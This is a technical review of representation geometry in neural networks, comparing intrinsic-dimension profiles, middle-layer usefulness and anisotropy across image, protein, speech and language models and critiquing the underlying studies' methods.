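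They also measured ESM-2, a family of transformers that learn to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Here the three model sizes processed the same proteins, and the peak still rose with model size, from about 20 to 25 to 32. After the peak, the dimension dropped to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half the network, before climbing back towards its input value. The plateau layers were the best at placing distantly related proteins near each other, with an overlap of about 0.8, compared with 0.4 in the last hidden layer. A protein sequence is a string of letters from an alphabet of about 20, so it is closer to a text than to a photograph, but ESM-2's early peak and fall look much like those of iGPT.

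In both families, the early peak in intrinsic dimension formed first during training, and the layers after it were compressed only later. In the largest iGPT, the early peak appeared within 130,000 training steps. iGPT's second peak also appeared late in training.

### Language models

Valeriani and colleagues had only preliminary results for text. They saw no second peak in intrinsic dimension in GPT-2-XL, but they found three peaks in Llama 2 70B on sentences from film reviews.

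Cheng and colleagues studied language models much more thoroughly. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections: novels, Wikipedia articles and a mixture of web text, books and code. They used Gride, usually at a scale of about 32 neighbours, to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the last-token representations in five 32-layer models. In four of the models, the dimension was high from about layer 7 to layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five had a second peak towards the end, which was lower than the first except in OLMo. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models they tried them on.

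The peak was also absent before training, and in Pythia, whose developers published copies of the model saved during training, it grew as training went on. These controls resemble the ones for image models, but the shuffling differs. Shuffling text disrupts the input and greatly shrinks the peak, whereas shuffling the labels of the digits left the input intact and removed the fall. Scrambling the patches of photographs would be closer to the text experiment.

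Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, models whose peak began earlier predicted the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the starting layer and the prediction error. Higher peaks also went with better prediction, but this correlation was weaker (−0.46) and could easily be due to chance. The 15 points come from only five models, and OPT, whose peak is late, may account for much of the result. Ansuini and colleagues linked accuracy to low dimension in the last layer, not at the peak, so their finding doesn't contradict this one.

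Later work has found the hump in many more language models. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* covers 28 of them and uses three estimators to measure dimension as the models answer multiple-choice questions. The estimates stayed between about 5 and 37, although the vectors had 768 to 4,096 coordinates. The hump was clearest in what each layer's small network adds to the vector, while the dimension of the running total changed more smoothly. It was sharp on questions about cause and effect, but flatter on questions about science and mathematics. Unlike in the image classifiers, the dimension of the last layer predicted accuracy poorly. The correlation was weak and uneven in the Llama family, and it disappeared among models that beat the baseline.

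Smaller models behave similarly. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) tested six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that their representations filled only 1 to 3 per cent of the available dimensions.

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, confirmed the peak in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, three of them new to this kind of study, and then tested which kinds of sentence raise intrinsic dimension. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether their four clauses were joined by "and" or by "that", which nests each clause inside the one before. Both versions had similar dimension in the early layers. The nested version then had higher dimension from the peak or just before it onward in all the models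 but one, where the difference began earlier. When the researchers instead placed a relative clause in the middle of a sentence, which makes it hard for people to follow, the dimension was higher only before the peak.

They also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next word. For the sentences joined by "and" or "that", removing a layer at the peak changed the prediction unusually often in four of the six models. Those four models therefore depend on the layers at the peak, although the experiment can't show that the high dimension itself is the reason.

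In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024), news articles produced a hump in every model, but pairs of questions from Quora did not always produce one. The paper contrasts this with the regular curves of convolutional networks and iGPT, and suggests that language models arrange their data in more varied ways. The contrast may be partly due to the choice of images, since most of the image curves come from ImageNet. An image curve can also lose its rise when the dataset changes, as in Ansuini and colleagues' digit network.

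### Vision transformers

Most current image models are neither convolutional networks nor pixel predictors like iGPT. In *TGO-II*, Kapil and Upla (2026) followed a small 12-layer vision transformer as it learned to classify 100 ImageNet classes, using TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the class token at each layer. By the end of training, the dimension rose to a maximum at layer 8, stayed high through layer 10 and then dropped, with one of the lowest values at layer 12. This is the same rise and fall seen in convolutional classifiers. But the result comes from a single model measured on 1,000 validation images, and Kapil and Upla did not test what information each layer contained.

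Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, compared more training objectives. They passed 80,000 ImageNet images through five large vision transformers: DINOv2, one model trained on labels, and three trained on images with text (CLIP, its open reproduction OpenCLIP, and BLIP). They measured the outputs of individual attention heads, which are only part of what a layer adds to the running total. In all five models, TwoNN estimates rose through the first half of the layers and fell towards the end. These curves are therefore more like the language-model curves for what a layer adds than the language-model curves for the whole vector.

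The number of principal components needed to cover 99 per cent of a head's variance kept growing through the last layer, while the TwoNN estimate fell. Basile and colleagues conclude that the later heads produce increasingly curved point clouds. This complicates Schulte and Rügamer's suggestion that changes in dimension across layers mainly reflect how evenly variation is spread over linear directions. It doesn't refute their suggestion, because a 99 per cent threshold counts many directions with very little variance, which barely affect entropy.

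The masked autoencoder MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, was not among the five, but there is indirect evidence that its dimension curve would look different. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) tests how many directions a simple readout needs to recover the depth and orientation of surfaces in a scene. In the early and middle layers of DINOv2, a few directions carried much of this information, while MAE spread it over more. The paper attributes the difference to MAE's pixel-level objective, which preserves fine texture. But a model can store one kind of information in few directions and still have a high overall dimension, so this experiment doesn't show how MAE's intrinsic dimension changes across layers.

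*Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) fed time series to pretrained vision transformers and estimated the intrinsic dimension at each layer using all the data, a half, a quarter and an eighth. The estimates depend on the sample size, but the layer with the highest dimension was the same each time, which is some evidence that the position of a peak can be trusted.

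### Where the peak comes and how the curve ends

| Models | Training objective | Vector for each input | High point, as a share of depth | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, ResNet | Class labels | Whole layer | 0.2–0.4 | Fall to the lowest values |
| ViT-Small | Class labels | Class token | About 0.7 | Fall to some of the lowest values |
| iGPT | Next pixel colour | Average of tokens | Before 0.4 | Second peak in the larger models, then close to the input value |
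| ESM-2 | Hidden amino acids | Average of tokens | First third | Rise towards the input value |
| Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Pythia | Next word piece | Last token | About 0.2–0.6 | Second peak, usually lower |
| OPT | Next word piece | Last token | About 0.5–0.7 | Second, lower peak |

Both the earliest and the latest peaks in the table belong to image classifiers, so the position of the peak doesn't separate image models from text models. Position also varies among language models, as OPT peaks later than others of the same size and design.

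Some of the variation probably comes from the choice of vector. A class token enters the network identical for every image, so its vectors start as a single point and spread out only as attention brings in information from the patches. The last token of a text starts as one of a limited number of vocabulary vectors and also gains information from its context. In iGPT, the average over an image's tokens starts as little more than a count of the pixels of each colour. All three start with less information about the input than a whole layer of a convolutional network contains, so we would expect their dimension to rise. But added context does not fully explain the rise, because the last token of a shuffled text receives information from just as many words and its dimension stays low.

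The end of the curve depends more clearly on the training objective. Classifiers, both convolutional networks and the vision transformer, end with a low dimension because a class label requires the network to keep very little about a photograph. iGPT also processes ImageNet photographs, but it has to predict exact colours, and its dimension rises again after the minimum. So does that of ESM-2, which has to predict particular amino acids. In language models, Cheng and colleagues found that information about which words the input contained faded on the way to the peak and tended to return afterwards, which fits a model preparing to predict a specific word. However, the smallest iGPT and GPT-2-XL had no second peak, so predicting tokens does not always produce one.

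### Is the meaning there at the peak or after it?

Valeriani and colleagues found that in iGPT, images of the same class come closest together after the first peak, when the dimension is low. In language models, Cheng and colleagues found signs of meaning while the dimension was still high. They trained small networks, called probes, to tell from a sentence's vector at a given layer whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, whether a random word had replaced a noun or verb, and whether two clauses were in the wrong order. Accuracy generally reached or came close to its maximum during the peak in dimension and then stayed high. Cheng and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the earlier results, and suggest that the difference may come partly from the methods, because Valeriani and colleagues averaged tokens and compared neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues used last tokens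 and trained probes.

A probe and a nearest-neighbour test can give different results on the same representations. Suppose two classes differ by one unit along a single coordinate, while the inputs vary by about as much along thirty others. A probe can learn to use only the coordinate that separates the classes, and so classify every point correctly. But the distance between two points depends on all 31 coordinates, so many of a point's nearest neighbours will belong to the other class. If later layers shrink the other thirty coordinates, a point's nearest neighbours will come from its own class and the intrinsic dimension will fall, even though those layers have added no information about the input. Semantic information could therefore be available to a probe at the layer where intrinsic dimension peaks, but become the main influence on distances only in later layers.

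Results within language models support this reading, since the timing changes with the test even when the modality stays the same. Valeriani and colleagues applied their neighbour test to film reviews in Llama 2 70B. Neighbours agreed best on a review's sentiment (positive or negative) at the first minimum in intrinsic dimension after a peak, 0.3 of the way through the layers. Agreement on object class in iGPT had followed a similar pattern. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* uses a third test, which converts each layer's vector directly into scores for the possible answers. On the science and mathematics questions, the sharpest gain in accuracy always came after the peak. The neighbour result comes from only one large model and one set of film reviews. A firmer answer would need probes and neighbour tests on the same layers of both iGPT and a language model.

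## Are the middle layers the most useful ones in vision models too?

To search documents by meaning or sort photographs into categories, engineers often take the vectors from one layer of a trained model, without retraining it, and train a simple classifier on them. They usually choose the last layer, although in language models a layer near the middle tends to work better. In vision models, the best layer depends on how far the new task is from what the model learned to do. The last layer is often best for recognising familiar kinds of photographs, but in many image models an earlier layer works better for other tasks. The training objective therefore seems to matter more than the modality. There is much weaker evidence that next-token prediction in particular is what makes the middle layers of language models more useful.

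### The middle-layer advantage in text

Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a standard collection of tests for vectors that represent texts. The tasks included spotting duplicate questions, grouping scientific papers by subject and judging how similar two sentences are. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. Average gains ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. This held for Pythia, BERT and Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far.

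The advantage of middle layers looks smaller in newer language models. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. They averaged each text's token vectors. Moving from the last layer to one at 60 per cent of the depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 2.0 to 3.5 points when they also replaced the layer's final output with the rescaled vectors that enter its small network. So part of the apparent effect of depth may depend on where within a layer one reads the vectors.

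Skean and colleagues also computed the matrix-based entropy of token clouds from Wikipedia articles. In Pythia, entropy fell in the middle layers, then rose again. This dip grew during training and was deeper in larger versions of the model (from 14 million to 1 billion parameters). It also deepened when the researchers replaced some of a text's words with repeats of others. They suggest that the middle layers discard redundant detail and keep what is useful for many tasks, though a few outlier tokens with extreme values could also produce such a dip.

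According to the paper's text, Mamba's curves were flatter than Pythia's, although one figure caption groups the two models together. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, with little dip, but its middle layers still beat its last layer, so it is hard to treat the dip as the cause of the middle-layer advantage.

### One autoregressive image model

Skean and colleagues trained probes on ImageNet at each layer of five vision models, ViT, BEiT, DINOv2, MAE and AIM. In the first four, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. In AIM, entropy dipped and accuracy peaked at intermediate layers, much like in Pythia. AIM was also the only autoregressive model of the five, meaning that it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training causes the pattern, whatever the modality.

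El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues (2024) had already noticed, in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models*, that the last layer of their model, AIM, was not its best. They trained four versions with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, and using the best layer instead of the last raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 to 1.7 points. In the largest version, accuracy was 84.0 per cent at layer 20 and 82.4 per cent at layer 32, the last. They thought this was because predicting image patches is so different from classifying images that the best features for classification need not be in the last layer. This explanation would apply to any model tested on a task unlike the one it was trained on, whether or not it is autoregressive.

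We can't determine which explanation is right from a single autoregressive model, and AIM differs from the other four in several ways besides its objective. During training, most of its patches could attend only to earlier ones. It has no class token, and its last layer feeds into a stack of 12 small networks that predict the pixels. Its training images came mostly from a filtered collection of 2 billion web images.

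El-Nouby and colleagues trained a pair of models that would allow a fair comparison. Both used the architecture and training settings of their smallest model, but the autoregressive model predicted the next patch while the other filled in hidden patches. With three-quarters of the patches hidden, the second model reached 77.8 per cent on ImageNet, against 78.2 per cent for the autoregressive one. Comparing the two layer by layer would test Skean and colleagues' claim directly, but the published comparison gives only one accuracy for each model.

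Other autoregressive models fit the claim. iGPT groups images by class best about 40% of the way through its layers. *Listening Forward* (2026) describes three sizes of a model that predicts a learned vector for the next patch of a sound recording's spectrogram. In all three, a linear classifier for sounds scored highest near the middle of the network and 3 to 5 points lower at the last layer. But these results don't show that autoregressive training is necessary for the middle layers to be the most useful.

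### Image models that learn in other ways

Like BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, ESM-2 learns by filling in hidden amino acids, and its middle layers group related proteins much better than its last layer does. If next-token prediction is not what makes the middle layers most useful, image models that learn by filling in hidden patches should also be best in the middle. Skean and colleagues found that MAE and BEiT are not, but the evidence about MAE is conflicting.

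*MIM-Refiner* (Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues, 2024) measured how well an ImageNet photograph's nearest neighbours predict its category at each layer of MAE and three related models. In the larger versions of all four, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and the drop after the peak grew with model size. Linear probes that label each part of a scene showed a similar pattern.

MAE consists of a large encoder, which processes the visible quarter of the patches, and a small decoder, which reconstructs the rest. Researchers normally discard the decoder after training. Alkin and colleagues measured how much each encoder layer improved the reconstruction and neighbour accuracy. The middle layers greatly improved neighbour accuracy but hardly improved the reconstruction. In the last layers, the reconstruction improved while neighbour accuracy fell. They argue that when the encoder is large, the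 small decoder can't improve the reconstruction further by itself, so training turns the last encoder layers into additional decoder layers.

The choice of test may explain why Skean and colleagues saw no decline in MAE. They trained probes, which can do well at layers where comparing neighbours does badly. In Alkin and colleagues' results, neighbour accuracy at the last layer fell from 60.6 to 58.1 per cent between two of the larger MAE sizes, while linear probe accuracy rose from 77.5 to 78.2 per cent. The probe could also use the three layers before the last. Model size may matter too, since the decline occurred mainly in large models.

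Alkin and colleagues then changed the objective of a trained model. They attached small networks to the last 12 layers of the larger MAE and trained it for a few more epochs on the same ImageNet images, pulling each image's vector towards its nearest neighbour and away from other images. Neighbour accuracy at the last layer rose from 58.1 to 82.3 per cent. Clusters of images also matched the categories increasingly well from the middle layers to the last. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of separately built models, because the encoder and the images stayed the same. It shows that the objective can determine whether the last layers are useful, even when neither the old objective nor the new one is next-token prediction.

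Models trained to match images with captions also have intermediate layers that are more useful than the last one. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduces one such model, with 50 layers, and compares it with DINOv2 and AIMv2, AIM's successor. The best layer varied by task in all three. DINOv2 did well at spatial tasks such as estimating depth. But when a language model used DINOv2's vectors to answer questions about writing in images, performance peaked in the middle of the network and fell considerably by the end. The caption-matching model had intermediate layers about as good as AIMv2's best for language tasks and DINOv2's best for spatial tasks, but its last layer was very poor at some tasks of both kinds.

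The drop in the last layers was smaller for tasks that resembled the model's training. It persisted when the researchers trained the image model further to supply vectors to a language model with fixed weights. The average score across tests of reading, captioning and question answering was 76.9 with layer 41, 78.1 with layer 47 and 75.9 with layer 50.

The same paper traces how changes to the training recipe affected object detection in a smaller model. Together, these changes raised the best layer's score by almost 10 points, but the last layer's score stopped improving early on. Two of the changes, larger batches and a higher learning rate with a different optimiser, help the model fit the caption-matching objective but did not improve detection. The paper suggests that this model's last six layers mainly turn general features into the single vector the objective requires, much as the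 last layers of a large MAE turn them into pixels.

### Does the last layer fail on new tasks or new pictures?

These results favour the explanation that last layers specialise in the training task. A classifier's last layers should then be good for naming categories and worse for much else. In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a linear probe on a pretrained vision transformer estimated the distance of surfaces in a scene with an average error of 0.875 metres at layer 8 and about 0.99 metres at layer 12, the last. With random weights, the best error was about 1.07 metres. The paper attributes the last layer's larger error to its class-specific representation.

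But unfamiliar images may also make the last layers do worse. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) object that the image models Skean and colleagues compared had ImageNet in their training data. They probed the class token of an 86-million-parameter ViT, trained to classify ImageNet images, on 11 other datasets. The last layers did well on photographs of flowers, but much worse than earlier layers on small photographs with speckle noise. After they fine-tuned the whole model on each dataset, the last layer was the best on all 11. They concluded that unfamiliar images are the main reason the last layers do worse.

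Their experiment doesn't separate unfamiliar images from an unfamiliar task, because the further training taught the model both the new pictures and the new categories. They also had no direct measure of how unfamiliar each dataset was, so they ranked the datasets by accuracy after the further training, which may reflect how hard each dataset is rather than how unfamiliar. Unfamiliar images also can't explain why AIM and MAE models classified ImageNet best using a layer before the last. One in five of AIM's training images came from ImageNet, and Alkin and colleagues' MAE models up to the huge size had trained only on ImageNet.

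The later study by Odonnat and colleagues includes a better test. They trained classifiers on clean photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and tested them on versions with blur, noise, snow or altered contrast. The categories stayed the same, so only the pictures became less familiar. Averaged over 15 vision models, the best layer was earlier when the damage was heavier. Unfamiliar images therefore seem to favour earlier layers, in addition to any effect of an unfamiliar task.

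The same study allows a rough check on the effect of autoregressive training because it includes AIMv2, which learns to predict image patches and captions in sequence. The table gives averages over 18 datasets for the four models with about 307 million parameters. The gain is how much better the best probed location does than the last layer's output, where the probed locations include different layers and different points within a layer.

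| Model | Training objective | Accuracy at the last layer (%) | Gain from the best place (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Class labels | 66.0 | 4.4 |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | 78.0 | 2.4 |
| DINOv3 | Self-distillation | 79.8 | 1.7 |
| AIMv2 | Next patch and caption | 79.4 | 1.8 |

The ordinary classifier gained the most, which suggests that next-token prediction is not the main cause, since AIMv2 should then have gained more. AIMv2's gain ranged from zero on flower photographs to 6.9 points on quick drawings. AIMv2 makes its predictions with a separate decoder, which may keep its encoder from specialising as AIM does.

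These gains don't reflect depth alone. Across the vision models, the best place was most often inside the last layer, in the wide middle of its small network, whereas in the language models it was usually at 50 to 70 per cent of the depth. Odonnat and colleagues also averaged the patch vectors of every model, which may put ViT at a disadvantage because it predicts the label from its class token alone. In their earlier experiment, which used the class token, the last layers still failed on unfamiliar pictures, so averaging can't be the only reason for the gains.

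Specialisation in the training task explains more of the evidence than autoregressive training does, but it is hard to test because nobody has an independent measure of how far apart two tasks are. A researcher might call a task distant simply because the last layer did badly on it. BEiT also does not fit this explanation well, because it learns to fill in hidden patches and yet its accuracy rose up to the last layer in Skean and colleagues' comparison.

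### Can a geometric score find the best layer?

Testing every layer requires labelled examples, so a score computed from the vectors alone would be useful. Skean and colleagues compared several such scores with average task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. The scores included entropy, curvature and three measures of how well a text's vector withstands small changes such as typing errors (DiME, InfoNCE and LiDAR). All were strongly related to performance, with curvature, DiME and InfoNCE among the strongest. In BERT, the strongest were the entropy of the dataset cloud and LiDAR, so the most informative score differed even between two language models.

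These relationships are also less impressive than they sound, because Pythia-410M has only 24 layers and the BERT model 12, and neighbouring layers are very similar. Two quantities that both change smoothly with depth will often look closely related even if neither affects the other.

It is also unclear whether higher or lower scores should go with better performance. In Pythia, the more compressed layers, which had lower values of every score except InfoNCE, performed better. Vision researchers have usually assumed the reverse. RankMe, which Garrido and colleagues introduced in 2023 for self-supervised image models, uses a high effective rank as a sign that a model will do well on new tasks. Skean and colleagues' theory associates higher entropy with more robust representations, which fits RankMe but not their own Pythia results. RankMe also compares whole models, usually at one layer near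 the end, whereas the Pythia result compares layers within one model, so a score could work for one comparison but not the other.

Some evidence suggests that high rank marks useful layers within an image model. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks several layers of a model and combines them. On photographs of cars, effective rank and isotropy (here, how evenly the variation is spread over directions) both peaked in the middle layers of CLIP's image encoder, and the method picked layers near these peaks. However, the method scores more isotropic layers higher, so this agreement is partly built in. It also uses labelled examples to check how well each layer predicts the categories, so it isn't a test of geometry alone.

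Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, tested whether the vectors of 26 image models from seven families of training objectives represent which shape is where. For a picture of a red circle to the left of a green square, for example, the right match would be a blue circle to the left of a yellow square, and the wrong matches would contain the same shapes in other arrangements. The colours always differ, so a model can't succeed by matching them. Accuracy ranged from 9 to 45 per cent.

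They computed three geometric scores from the models' vectors for ImageNet photographs and compared each with accuracy on the shapes. The first was the participation ratio, another count of the directions that share the variation, divided by the length of the vectors. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.10. The second, the share of variance outside the single largest direction, had a correlation of 0.11, and the third, the same share computed within small neighbourhoods, had a correlation of 0.02. With 26 models, none of these is distinguishable from zero. For instance, one direction accounts for 67 per cent of the variance in the base-size MAE, against 9 per cent in a CLIP model of the same size. The second score would therefore rank CLIP well above MAE, but MAE got 18.2 per cent of the matches right and CLIP got 13.8 per cent.

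Another measure correlated much more strongly with accuracy, at 0.69. Chung and Kim made small changes to the input and estimated how many independent directions the output moved in. They call this the effective rank of the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. The three most accurate models had the three highest values, but they were also the only ResNets. If we leave them out and recompute the correlation from the published figures, it falls to about 0.46, so part of the relationship may reflect architecture.

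Chung and Kim's result rules out a general ranking of image models by how evenly their vectors spread out. It does not show that RankMe fails at its original purpose. They accept that the usual geometric scores track performance on simpler tasks, such as recognising which objects are present, and they measured only one artificial task. The best layer also varies from task to task within a single model, so a score that does not depend on the task is unlikely to identify it reliably.

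*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) reached a similar result with a different score, which splits the vectors' coordinates into two random halves and measures how closely the halves agree in ranking the distances between inputs. Raju tested 170 vision models on six datasets. DINOv2 performed well on new tasks, yet it was in the bottom quarter for stability on five of the six. The score has a narrower use. On five datasets, higher stability went with more consistent results from probes that used only some of the coordinates, after accounting for how well the vectors suited the task. But the score depends on the choice of axes. In one example, rotating a set of vectors lowered it from 0.90 to nearly zero, even though the distances between the vectors stayed the same and a linear classifier using all the coordinates could undo the rotation.

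## Do image representations crowd into a narrow cone as text representations do?

In many language models, the vectors of unrelated words point in similar directions, as if packed into a narrow cone. This is also true of some image models but not others. Language models vary too, so the cone does not reliably distinguish text representations from image representations. Architecture explains part of the variation, and much of the rest comes from which vectors researchers compare.

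### What an average cosine measures

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen vectors. For two random directions in 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so even an average of 0.2 is far above what chance would produce.

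Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part, with a squared length of 4, and an individual part, with a squared length of 1. The individual parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another. The dot product of any two vectors is then 4 and each has a squared length of 5, so the cosine between them is 4/5, or 0.8. Subtracting the average vector removes the shared part, which lowers the cosine to about 0 but leaves the distances between the vectors unchanged.

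However, a value near zero after this subtraction is almost no evidence of how the vectors are arranged. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that K vectors of equal length that add up to zero always have an average cosine of exactly −1/(K − 1). For 1,000 such vectors the average is about −0.001, even if half of them point in one direction and half in the opposite direction.

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which a cloud of points is isotropic only if it varies equally in all directions. The location of the cloud's centre doesn't matter, so a round cloud far from the origin is isotropic even though its average cosine is high. Points split evenly between the two ends of a line centred on the origin are as anisotropic as possible, yet their average cosine is near zero. Researchers use "anisotropy" for both high average cosine and unequal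 variance, which causes some of the disagreements below.

### The cone in language models

*How Contextual Are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) introduced the average cosine as a measure for language models. In the last layer of GPT-2, the representations of almost any two words pointed in nearly the same direction.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures the shared part directly by computing an average vector for each vocabulary entry and then averaging those averages. In GPT-2, the length of this overall average grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. The entries' averages were typically about 0.8 times that length away from it in the early and middle layers, but only 0.3 times in the last. If those differences are at right angles to the overall average, the arithmetic of the earlier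 example gives cosines of about 0.6 and 0.9.

The shared part may consist of very few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution can be calculated. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this for four transformers with 768 coordinates each, using 500,000 pairs of tokens sampled from Wikipedia articles. Between one and five coordinates dominated the later layers of all four. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99 per cent of the average cosine.

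These coordinates also determined which pairs looked similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3 per cent of the variation in the old ones. Yet other coordinates mattered more to the model's predictions than the ones that dominated the cosine. Standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, brought the cosines closer to people's judgements of word similarity. The "narrow cone" in these models is therefore mostly an offset along a few axes, so we can't conclude that the other 760 or so coordinates are crowded.

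### Rare words and the softmax

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, attributed the narrow cone to rare words. A language model has an output vector for each word in its vocabulary and scores the word by the dot product of this vector with the current representation. At each training step, the softmax loss pulls the correct word's vector towards the representation and pushes every other word's vector away, in proportion to the probability the model gave that word. Rare words are seldom the correct word, so their vectors are mostly pushed. As *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) explains, they move away from most representations and end up clustered together, whatever the words mean.

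Rough arithmetic shows how far the pushes outweigh the pulls for a rare word. Early in training, a model with 50,000 vocabulary entries gives each a probability of about 1/50,000. Over ten million tokens, a word that occurs once gets one pull of about full strength and ten million pushes of about 1/50,000 each, which add up to about 200 times the pull. Many models use the same table for input and output vectors, so the crowding affects the first layer too.

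An image classifier with a thousand equally common classes has no such imbalance. In a thousand photographs, each class gets one pull of 0.999 and 999 pushes of 0.001, and the pull and pushes cancel along the direction that all the representations share. If rare words were the only cause, classifiers trained on ImageNet's nearly balanced classes should have no cone, and neither should MAE, which has no softmax over a vocabulary.

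### Speech and image models

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested the rare-word explanation on models to which it should not apply, beginning with language models that read characters or bytes. All had substantial anisotropy in at least one layer, and those that both read and predict characters or bytes seemed to have even more. This weakens the rare-word explanation but doesn't rule it out, because some of the 256 possible byte values rarely occur in ordinary text.

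In three speech transformers (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper), the average cosine similarity between representations was at least 0.2 in every layer. Results varied more among the four image transformers, which were tested on ImageNet. MiT, which was designed for labelling the parts of a scene, was isotropic, and ViT had a low average cosine similarity in all its layers. BEiT and DeiT were substantially anisotropic in some layers. DeiT was trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, so its anisotropy is hard to attribute to rare words.

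Most of the convolutional networks were isotropic. The exception was ResNet-50, whose average cosine was highest in the early layers and fell with depth. Godey and colleagues compared pairs of flattened feature maps for these networks, but apparently pairs of token vectors for the transformers. Flattening should raise the cosines, because it keeps what photographs have in common at each position, such as sky at the top. This makes the low values in the convolutional networks more convincing.

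Godey and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, which subtracts the average over a batch of images, helps keep convolutional networks isotropic. But ConvNeXt is isotropic without it, and ResNet-50 is anisotropic even though it uses batch normalisation. ResNet-50's anisotropy may come partly from its activation function, which sets negative numbers to zero at the end of each block. That step alone would give random noise centred on zero an average cosine of about 0.32.

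They also tested whether the cone forms because all the vectors drift in a shared direction, by checking whether layers with a longer average vector had a higher average cosine in each model. In the 2024 paper, they report that this relationship generally holds for image transformers but not for convolutional networks. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot had reported the reverse in an earlier version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023).

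The test can't settle the question in any case. If we scale every vector to length 1, the average cosine equals the squared length of their average, apart from a small correction for pairing vectors with themselves. A high average cosine therefore always means that the vectors share a direction. The length of the unscaled average also grows when all the vectors get longer, which can hide this relationship.

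### Does attention produce the cone?

Godey and colleagues propose that the cone helps transformers produce sharp attention, in which a few tokens receive most of the weight. Each token has a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that set how much information flows between the tokens.

They first took an untrained transformer layer and added the same vector to all its inputs. As they lengthened this vector, the attention weights became sharper. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs, whatever the vector's length. They then examined saved copies of a BERT model from different points in training. The average query and average key moved in the same direction in some heads and in opposite directions in others, which increased the magnitude of their dot product.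 Attention also became sharper overall.

One step in this explanation is doubtful, because a large dot product between the average query and the average key can't sharpen attention by itself. The softmax depends only on differences between a query's scores, and the average key adds the same amount to all of them, so it cancels out. A large average query can sharpen attention, but only if the keys vary along its direction, so that all tokens favour the same few keys.

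Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they found only correlations and did not prove that sharp attention requires a cone. Their evidence from training comes only from text models, because they knew of no image or speech models with checkpoints saved during training. The claim that attention also produces the cone in image models is therefore an extrapolation.

Their results include two transformers without much of a cone, MiT and ViT. CvT, one of the isotropic networks in their convolutional group, also uses attention. In language, *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) measured the cosine similarity between the output vectors of tokens in one short sentence, in each of four sizes of GPT-2. The similarities were above 0.90 in the small and medium models, but the large and extra-large models were isotropic.

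Machina and Mercer (2024) argued the opposite in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*. They found that the larger Pythia models have isotropic representations, and traced this to the normalisation step after the last layer. Pythia uses standard attention and is trained on next-token prediction, so neither makes a cone inevitable in a model's output.

### Newer evidence from language models

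In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in how models learn. They argue that frequent words stay close to their typical positions, so the variation during training is mostly in a few directions, which training then strengthens. In ten language models, they found the main directions of variation in early activations and compared the training gradients along them with those along an equal number of other directions. The gradients were usually much stronger along the main directions, often by a factor of ten or more, and the difference was greatest early in training.

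This comparison is partly circular, because the gradient of a linear layer is a sum of terms proportional to the layer's inputs and so tends to be large in directions where the inputs vary a lot. The same reasoning applies to linear layers in an image model. But the effect that word frequency has in language models would be much weaker in a classifier with balanced classes. Bernas and colleagues did not test image models, but if they are right, such a classifier should still be anisotropic, though less so than a language model.

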